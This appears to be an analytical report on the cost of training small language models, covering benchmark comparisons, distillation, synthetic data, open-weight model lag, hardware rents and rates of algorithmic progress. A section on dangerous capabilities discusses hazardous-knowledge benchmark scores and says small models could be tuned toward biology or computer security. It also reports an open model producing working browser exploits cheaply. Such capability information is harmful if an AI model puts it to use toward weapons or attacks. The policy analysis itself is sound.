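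Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions also lowers the budget at which a model's scores first rise above guessing. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise at around 10^22 FLOP, or about $23,000 on H100s rented at $3.25 an hour. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, their scores began to rise at around 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,400. Cheap models therefore look capable on multiple-choice tests in good part because they have been trained on multiple-choice questions.

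### Question formats and stored facts

A tester can give a base model multiple-choice questions in two formats. The first lists the answers with letters, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. The second, called the cloze format, leaves out the list, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Luo and colleagues counted each model's score in its better format. This is fair between the models they tested, but it gives all of them a small advantage over GPT-3 or PaLM, whose published scores come from a single format.

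The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared, without any fine-tuning, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the questions in cloze format instead of as multiple choice. They conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, and do not necessarily know more.

A model that can retrieve a fact in one format often can't retrieve it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when facts first become available in different kinds of question as a model trains. Once the model could retrieve a fact in some other format, it could also recognise it in a multiple-choice list by the expected point in 72% of cases, but could use it to complete a sentence in only 32%. A multiple-choice score may therefore overstate how much of its knowledge a model can use in writing.

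Small models can also store fewer facts. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about two bits of information per parameter if each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random strings and found about 3.6 bits. By these estimates, Puro-2B's two billion parameters can hold at most 0.5 to 0.9 GB. Its training text is several thousand times as large, and Gopher had 140 times as many parameters.

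This may be why Puro-2B looks most dated on MMLU, which covers many subjects, and most recent on arithmetic, which requires few facts and a reusable method. The limit matters less if the model can use a search engine, which could supply some of the missing facts.

### What more money buys at the same size

Luo and colleagues estimate that training Qwen3-1.7B, which is similar in size to Puro-2B, cost $479,000, about 70 times as much. Some of that difference comes from the much lower hourly rate they assume for consumer cards, but Qwen3-1.7B also used 22 times the training compute. Its average over the 15 tests is only 7.5 points higher than Puro-2B's.

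Qwen3-1.7B's lead is largest on tests of mathematical and coding skill, at 15 points. It is less than 5 points ahead on the other 11 tests, which depend more on knowledge. It scores 65.5 on MMLU, above Gopher but below the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

Newer training does not always raise the overall score. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-2B beats Qwen3-1.7B on the 11 knowledge and reasoning tests, but it does so much worse on mathematics and code that its overall average is about two points lower. Luo and colleagues tested only the base versions, so later training stages may close that gap.

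There is no sign of a hard ceiling, though. Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B, which has a different internal design, scored 68.7 on MMLU, slightly higher than Chinchilla, even though it has only about a fiftieth as many parameters. The reservations about multiple-choice tests apply to that score too. Still, a better design or better text seems to help a small model more than extending the same training run, but neither has brought any model of this size near GPT-4's 86.4.

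### The distance from today's frontier

MMLU and GSM8K cannot measure the gap to current frontier models, which answer nearly all of the questions correctly. MMLU-Pro separates models better because it is harder, with up to ten answer choices per question and more reasoning required. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4o, a frontier model of that year, scored 72.6%. Puro-2B scores 25.8%, which is not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing and almost 47 points behind even the 2024 frontier.

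The gap is probably widest on long tasks in which a model works as an agent, for example by running commands on a computer, reading the results and choosing the next step. METR, the evaluation non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In its 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations could complete half of the tasks that take less than a minute, and GPT-4 could complete half of those that take a few minutes. The frontier models of 2026 can complete half of the tasks that take hours.

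No one appears to have published agent results for Puro-2B, and Luo and colleagues leave agent skills to future work. There are two reasons to expect very low scores. First, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. Second, Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B on passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 2,900 words, and the record of a long task quickly becomes much longer than that. Further training can enable the model to handle longer text, but it would add to the cost.

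Equal scores on the older tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a model does this kind of work. A cheap model in 2026 may match PaLM at arithmetic, but PaLM also lacked the abilities that now distinguish frontier models.

### Dangerous capabilities of small models

There is very little published evidence on dangerous capabilities in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A brief search found no tests for such capabilities in Puro-2B or any comparable model pretrained by a small team, though some may exist. Researchers concentrate on the most capable systems. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, a typical study from 2026, covers 14 models from leading families, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the 14 is known to be in this size range.

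The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists several suitable tests for biology, including WMDP-Bio, the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The review warns that contamination can inflate scores, and that a low score doesn't prove a hazardous capability is absent.

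Zephyr-7B has seven billion parameters and an MMLU score of 58.1, almost the same as Puro-2B's. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024), which introduced the test, reports that Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. If general and hazardous knowledge are related in the same way in Puro-2B, it would also score far above guessing. But Puro-2B's training text may have contained much less biology, and recognising a correct answer in a list is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work.

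General scores are a poor substitute for testing hazardous knowledge directly, because a developer can choose what a small model is good at. Puro-2B reached the level of 2022 frontier models in arithmetic, while its general knowledge stayed at or below the 2021 level. A team that gave biology or computer security the same emphasis might get a similarly uneven model, and its MMLU average would hardly reflect the added skill. A single GPU is enough to run a multiple-choice test such as WMDP on a two-billion-parameter model, so cost does not explain the lack of results.

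## What a small run takes from larger models

The $6,900 reported for Puro-2B covers the GPU time for one training run. Larger models had already written much of the text in that run from scratch, rewritten it from existing pages, or helped select it from the web. Other organisations paid for that computing, and Puro-2B's developers could download the results.

### The upstream ledger for Puro-2B

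Luo and colleagues publish the number of tokens they took from each collection of text, which is enough for a partial account.

| Input | Amount used | Who did the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic web text (Nemotron) | 137 billion tokens | Nvidia |
| Synthetic code (Nemotron) | 43 billion tokens | Nvidia |
| Cosmopedia-v2, model-written textbooks and stories | 55 billion tokens (27 billion, used twice) | Hugging Face |
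| Code and mathematics rewritten by a model (Swallow) | 47 billion tokens | A research group in Tokyo |
| Instruction data, such as worked solutions and records of tool use | 12.7 billion tokens | Many publishers |
| Quality scores for choosing text | Collections supplying 929 billion tokens | The publishers and Luo and colleagues |
| Trial models for comparing sources | 39 runs | Luo and colleagues |

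The first five rows add up to 294 billion tokens, or 21% of the training text. This text made up 38% of the first phase and 14% of the second. The total includes all the instruction data, although people wrote some of it. The true share could still be higher, because the published list does not show how much of the remaining text, including the 118 billion tokens of UltraData-Math, was written or rewritten by models.

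Quality scores affected far more of the text. Luo and colleagues mostly used scores that came with the data, but they scored Nvidia's two web collections themselves with PreSelect, a small ready-made classifier. Such classifiers take little compute to run, but they may have been trained on a much larger model's judgements. For FineWeb-Edu, which supplied 60 billion tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded a sample of web pages for educational value, and a small classifier then learned to predict those grades.

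Luo and colleagues call the starting point for their trial models a Qwen3-0.6B checkpoint, but its earlier training covered only 86 billion tokens, so the team seems to have borrowed Alibaba's design and not its trained parameters. The trials took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 9% of the final run's compute, and would have cost about $600 at the team's own rate.

### The compute behind the text

At two operations per active parameter for each token, the compute needed to write a collection is roughly:

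C ≈ 2 × P × T

Here P is the number of parameters the writing model uses per token, and T is the number of tokens it writes. T is about 267 billion if Cosmopedia-v2 is counted only once. The list of sources doesn't give the sizes of the writing models, so P has to be assumed. If they used 8 billion parameters per token on average, the writing took 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the compute in Puro-2B's final run. At 30 billion parameters, it would have taken about as much as the final run, and at 70 billion, more than twice as much.

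These estimates are low for rewritten text, because the model must also process the original page. They also leave out text that publishers generated and then discarded. But they may count some text twice, since samples used in the two phases can overlap.

Training the models that wrote the text took far more compute than generating it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.8 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, about 250 and 290 times the compute of the Puro-2B run. These figures only show the scale of training a large open-weight model, and smaller models may have written most of Puro-2B's text.

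Attributing that whole amount to Puro-2B would make little sense, because many other projects use the same models and datasets. The upstream cost is close to zero for a team planning a budget, as long as the data remain available. But leaving out the upstream compute is misleading when estimating how much compute a capability requires or deciding how much a law should count. Puro-2B matched PaLM on GSM8K with about 1/150 of the training compute. If the models that wrote its synthetic training text used 30 billion parameters per token, adding only the compute for that writing would raise the fraction to about 1/75.

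### Why a small model learns more per token

Ordinary web pages contain many tokens from menus, advertisements, repeated phrases and names that no model could predict. Training on those tokens takes as much compute as training on a clear explanation. A larger model can remove the clutter and restate the content, so that more of the small model's training is on useful material. It can also write several versions of the same page. A small model needs to see a fact many times before it stores it reliably, and varying the wording provides that repetition without making the model more likely to memorise one sentence.

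Larger models can also write worked solutions, which are easier to learn from than answers alone. If a page gives only the result of 17 × 24, a small model has to do the whole calculation before writing the next token to predict "408". A larger model can write out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. The small model then learns three easier predictions and a method it can use on other numbers. When it later writes out the same steps, it also does more computation on each problem, because it runs once for every token.

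Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is distillation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe how they did this for a model with three billion parameters at the Chinese company Sina Weibo:

1. They collected problems with reliable answers or automatic tests, and generated variations on them.
2. Larger teacher models attempted each new problem several times, and the most common answer became the reference answer.
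3. The teachers wrote several complete solutions per problem, including the intermediate steps.
4. Filters removed solutions with wrong answers, code that failed its tests, and clearly faulty reasoning.

Taking the teacher's most common answer across several attempts makes the labels more reliable. If a teacher is right 70% of the time, the majority answer from five independent attempts would be right about 84% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Keeping several solutions to each problem also exposes the small model to different approaches, which helps when it starts learning from its own attempts.

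A developer with access to the teacher's internal probabilities can pass on still more information. In ordinary training, the loss at one position is −log q(x), where x is the actual next token and q(x) the probability the small model gave it. In this form of distillation the loss is:

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the teacher's probability for it. After "The cat sat on the", a page might continue with "sofa". The teacher's probabilities also show that "mat" and "floor" would have been reasonable, so the small model learns about many words from a single position. But the teacher has to run on all the training text, and the method is simplest when both models share a vocabulary. A small model can train on ready-made synthetic text without running a teacher or matching its vocabulary.

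### A comparison at equal compute

The 39 equally long trial runs for Puro-2B allow a rough test of whether model-written text helps. During each run, the share of text from the source being tested rose from zero to 80%, and the rest came from the original mixture. The tested source's share averaged 48%, so each source contributed about 4 billion tokens.

| Text being tested | Written or rewritten by a model | MATH | Average of two code tests | Average of nine English tests |
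|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron high-quality web pages | No | 1.2 | 4.5 | 48.7 |
| Nemotron synthetic web text | Yes | 1.1 | 5.9 | 48.5 |
| FineMath, mathematical web pages | No | 1.7 | 3.5 | 47.8 |
| SwallowMath-v2 | Yes | 4.6 | 3.9 | 47.8 |
| StarCoder, existing programs | No | 0.5 | 5.4 | 47.8 |
| Swallow-Code-v2, highest-scored sample | Yes | 0.9 | 9.7 | 47.8 |

Models trained on rewritten text did better in mathematics and code. The model trained on SwallowMath-v2 solved about 230 of the 5,000 MATH problems, while the one trained on FineMath solved 87. Model-written text made almost no difference on general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Selecting existing text carefully could work at least as well as rewriting it. The model trained on MegaMath-Code, a selection of existing programs, had the highest average score on the code tests, at 11.8.

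This is weak evidence for a general rule, because each source had only one run and the paired sources differ in more than who wrote them. A proper experiment would train one model on the original pages and another on rewritten versions of the same pages, and repeat both runs.

The trials also matched only the compute used to train the small model, about 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP each. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need eight times as much just to write 4 billion tokens. Model-written text makes economic sense mainly because many runs can use it or one small model will serve many users.

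### Post-training an open-weight model for $7,800

A team can benefit from much more of other developers' compute by starting from a finished open-weight model and paying only for post-training, chiefly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An earlier Sina Weibo model, VibeThinker-1.5B, shows how much these stages can improve a small model on a budget similar to Puro-2B's. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a total training cost of $7,800.

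They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics. They tested the resulting model on AIME and HMMT, two demanding mathematics competitions for school students, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table compares its scores with those of the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 reasoning model with more than 400 times as many parameters.

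| Test | Starting model | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.0 | 51.1 | – |

During fine-tuning, which came first, the team saved the model at intervals and measured how often at least one of several attempts at a problem was correct. This measure favours a model that can find different solutions, even if its first attempt is often wrong. The team kept the best saved version for each of four areas of mathematics, then averaged the parameters of these versions into a single model.

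Reinforcement learning then made the correct solutions more likely. The model attempted each problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training strengthened attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, the group provides no signal. The team therefore gave each problem a weight that depends on p, the share of correct attempts:

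w = exp(−γD), where D = p log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.5)

D is zero when the model solves a problem in half of its attempts, so that problem gets the full weight of 1. If γ is 1, for example, a problem the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.69, and one it always solves gets 0.5.

This method needs a model that sometimes solves the problems itself, though it doesn't need a teacher's solution to each one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and all the problems are equally hard. With a success rate of 6.7%, the starting model's AIME 2024 score, it would get at least one correct answer on two thirds of the problems. At 0.6%, its HMMT score, it would do so on only 9%. Fine-tuning raises the success rate, and it works better on a well-pretrained model.

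### What the starting model contributes

The $7,800 excludes the cost of pretraining the starting model. Luo and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-1.5B alone cost $216,800, about 28 times as much. At $3.25 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $7,800 buys 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 2% of the compute used to pretrain that model. The true share may be smaller, because reinforcement learning usually has lower utilisation, as the chips spend much of their time generating text.

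The starting scores also understate the base model's ability. It had learned a good deal of mathematics, but nobody had trained it to write long solutions and check them, so some of the improvement comes from teaching it to use what it already knew. In Puro-2B's fine-tuning runs, the stronger of two base models stayed ahead on average after identical training, which suggests that the quality of the base model still matters after fine-tuning. A direct test would apply the VibeThinker recipe to both Puro-2B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

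Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Alibaba released the starting model in 2024, before the 2025 competitions, so its pretraining text could not have contained their questions, but the later training data could have contained similar ones. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the half-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 test is too small to be meaningful.

The later VibeThinker-3B started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and scored 94.3 on AIME 2026 and 80.2 on LiveCodeBench v6. Its developers removed training examples that shared word sequences with the tests, but this method misses reworded questions. In LeetCode programming contests from late April to the end of May 2026, 96.1% of its submissions passed. That result is better evidence because the problems were new.

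Both models are still specialists. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a considerable gap in general knowledge between the 1.5-billion-parameter model and larger ones, and say they did not release it as a ready-to-use product. They report a similar gap for the 3B model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. They suggest that a small model can hold a compact, reusable method of reasoning, but that broad knowledge needs room for many separate facts. Puro-2B's results also fit this explanation, although two specialist models are too few to establish a general rule.

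### How far open-weight models lag

A team can start from a large open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152, while the original GPT-4 scored 126.

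Standard tests may not capture the whole gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the index tests coding with a simple command-line loop, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

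*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in computer security at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the results don't apply to other capabilities or show how soon open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026.

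A newer estimate is slightly higher. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index of computer-security skills.

Some open-weight models may depend on closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspect GLM-5.2 is a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If true, a small team that trains GLM-5.2 further also benefits from the compute used to train two closed models.

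### Pretraining or further training

If the goal is capability, $1,000 to $10,000 is better spent building on an open-weight model than pretraining one from scratch. Anyone can download Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was trained with about 1,100 times the compute that $10,000 buys in H100 time, or around $11 million worth.

Further training of a large model can also be cheap. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion parameters per token. One pass over 640 million tokens, the size of the Tulu-3 instruction set in Puro-2B's data, would take 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost about $190 at 40% utilisation or $770 at 10%. The main difficulty is memory. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 470 GB of the 640 GB on a machine with eight H100s, which leaves too little for ordinary training. The team would have to rent several machines or train only a small set of added parameters.

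Many teams could get what they need by using an existing model, without training anything. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. No model pretrained for a few thousand dollars is known to do anything comparable, so limiting the compute a team uses itself would not limit the capability it can get.

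Pretraining is still the right choice for a team that wants to study pretraining, control everything in the training text, or avoid another developer's licence. Puro-2B's developers could compare different orders of the same text only because they ran the training themselves. A team that wants the strongest mathematics model it can get for $7,000 would do better to start from a model another developer has already pretrained.

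## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A few thousand dollars of pretraining still buys much less capability than anyone can download for free. That could change if a dollar buys more computing, or if a given capability takes less of it:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

The cost of a given capability falls as hardware gets cheaper and as training methods improve, and the two rates multiply. If each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the annual fall in cost is a factor of 4.2. Cheaper hardware brings a small team closer to a legal compute threshold, whereas better methods reduce the compute a capability requires without changing how much the team can buy.

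### How much more computing a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the combined speed of all the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The ratio grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a long forecast, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. The GB300, a Blackwell chip sold from 2025, offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 from 2016, which is growth of about 50% a year.

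Older estimates are lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the rate in its title. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, a figure that doesn't account for price.

The number format affects these rates. Epoch AI's newer measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so an H100 gets the same score in BF16 as in FP8, where it is twice as fast. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 8-bit speed would give a higher rate, but part of that rate would be a one-time gain from changing formats. For Puro-2B, that gain was a factor of only 1.34.

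The rate also depends on which price is used. The 49% covers only the chips, and it values Google's and Amazon's chips at what they pay to have them made. Epoch AI also has a series for leading GPUs that includes each GPU's share of the cost of an eight-GPU server. Neither series covers consumer cards like the RTX 5090, so applying their rates to Puro-2B's hardware is a guess.

### Rents rose in 2026

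Renters saw the opposite trend in 2026, when the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. News reports disagree about the size of the rise in Ornn's figures. Asianet Newsable gives 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%. The latter also reports that H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level before rising from May. With a rise of 35% to 54%, a dollar rents 26% to 35% less H100 time than it did in January.

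Customers typically pay less than the list price to rent an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. Renting is still expensive compared with owning. Even at the lower price, rent from an H100 in constant use would cover its $26,000 purchase price in about 13 months, not counting the cost of electricity and the rest of the server.

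Switching to a newer chip recovers only some of the loss. According to Asianet Newsable, Nebius now charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, a newer Blackwell chip. The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so it gives a renter about 20% more computing per dollar at full speed.

Rental prices depend on current demand for chips, and they can rise for a year or more even as the chips improve. For owned hardware, it is reasonable to assume gains of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year over a decade, but a team planning to rent in 2027 shouldn't count on any gain.

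### Estimating progress in methods

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method reaches the same performance as an older one with half the compute. Researchers usually count gains from better training text as part of algorithmic efficiency. They rarely retrain old and new methods at large scale to compare them, so most estimates come from published models. Developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

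The usual historical estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, C, and related it to training compute, F:

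C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, F, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models. Models in the same family share a recipe, so differences in their capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k known, b can be calculated for every model, and among frontier models that were not distilled it rose by 0.297 a year. A year's increase in b lets the natural logarithm of F fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, with no loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year.

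The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family about 20. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level on a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for low compute between 2023 and 2025. The median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement of each level is 60-fold. The analyst expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

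A small team is catching up to existing models, but there are reasons to expect its pretraining costs to fall more slowly than the MIRI estimate suggests. That estimate includes gains from post-training, which a pretraining budget doesn't cover. A later developer can also distil an earlier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the small model's compute would make this look like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the full MIRI post adds that developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks, and that test questions leak over time.

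Fitting a trend to a few record-setting models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, by Epoch AI's figures, performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise more than 200 million times in a year. The same article gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

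Several estimates cluster around 3 to 4 times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cautions that they measure different things. One concerns training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a third is based on open-model prices with the fall in hardware prices removed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Do small runs gain as much?

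All these rates could be wrong for a $5,000 run if new methods help large runs more than small ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that the rate is the same at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, because they had too little data to check.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with experiments. At small scale, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network language models commonly used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the savings from the individual changes would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better text, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total reduction stayed below 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in estimates from historical models.

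Scale explains much of the difference. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for an old method and as C^(−q) for a new one, with q larger than p. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(p/q), so the saving grows as:

saving ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p is two thirds of q, for example, a run with 1,000 times the compute gets ten times the saving. Gundlach and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared LSTMs with Transformers. The saving was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. Most other changes gave about the same saving at every scale the researchers tested.

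They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text by 3.7, and the remaining changes by 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023.

At Puro-2B's hourly rate, $5,000 buys almost exactly this much compute. By this measure, a $5,000 run is large enough to benefit from most past progress. But most of the total gain came from the switch to Transformers, which has already happened. The other two factors multiply to about 9.6, or only 1.5 times a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. Adding the highest allowances for better text and tokenisers raises the yearly rate to about 1.9 times.

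These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the scale of interest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also looked for changes in scaling exponents in their historical data and found a very small effect. The experiments separate causes better, but the historical data include larger models.

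Another set of experiments is closer to a small team's situation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained new models with combinations of training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, better text alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

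That may be too low for a $5,000 budget, which buys about 1,200 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They expect some recipe changes to help more at larger scales, but suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Their study also excludes synthetic data, which made up a substantial part of Puro-2B's training text.

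| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, many benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | – |
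| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The range for the first estimate comes from a later recalculation that Epoch AI reports. The range in the last row is one standard deviation either side of the estimate, and covers the noise in the tests but not the choice of recipes and text collections.

### Checking the rates against older models

The scores of cheap models allow a direct check of how fast the cost falls. If a new model matches an old one with R times less compute after t years, the compute needed falls by a factor of R^(1/t) a year. Puro-2B came out 4.7 years after Gopher and used 34 times less compute, which gives a factor of 34^(1/4.7), or about 2.1, a year.

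| Test | Older model | Newer model | Compute ratio | Years | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3, 43.9 | Puro-2B, $2,160 version, 49.7 | 53 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Gopher, 60.0 | Puro-2B, 57.4 | 34 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 67.6 | Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B, 68.7 | 21 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | PaLM, 56.5 | Puro-2B, 59.7 | 150 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

None of these pairs is an exact match. Puro-2B is 2.6 points short of Gopher, so 2.1 is slightly too high for that row, while the cheaper version beats GPT-3 by almost six points, so 1.9 is too low. The Falcon result depends on an uncertain token count. GSM8K gives the fastest rate, but Puro-2B's developers added a lot of mathematics to its training text.

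Other corrections could lower or raise these estimates. Counting the compute larger models used to write Puro-2B's synthetic text could double that model's total compute, which would reduce the Gopher figure to about 1.8. Removing the average advantage newer models get from training on test-like material would leave Puro-2B with about 50 on MMLU. It would then beat GPT-3 with one-nineteenth of the compute, a gain of at least 1.6 times a year. On the other hand, a larger, less overtrained model should have scored higher for the same compute.

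Epoch AI made a similar comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a later open-weight model trained with about the same compute, and estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year on MMLU. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, methods contributed 1.7 to 1.9, which points to the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

For broad knowledge in a run of this size, the evidence best fits a cost that falls by a factor of about 2 a year. Factors of 1.5 and 3 are both plausible, and 3 is more likely for skills that developers target. Factors of 10 or more have little support at this scale unless much of the improvement comes from distillation or post-training.

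### What it takes to find better methods

The projection also depends on whether methods keep improving, and much of the research behind those improvements has needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $90 on H100s at $3.25 an hour and 40% utilisation. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, would cost about $1,400. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took hardly any FLOP but needed a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

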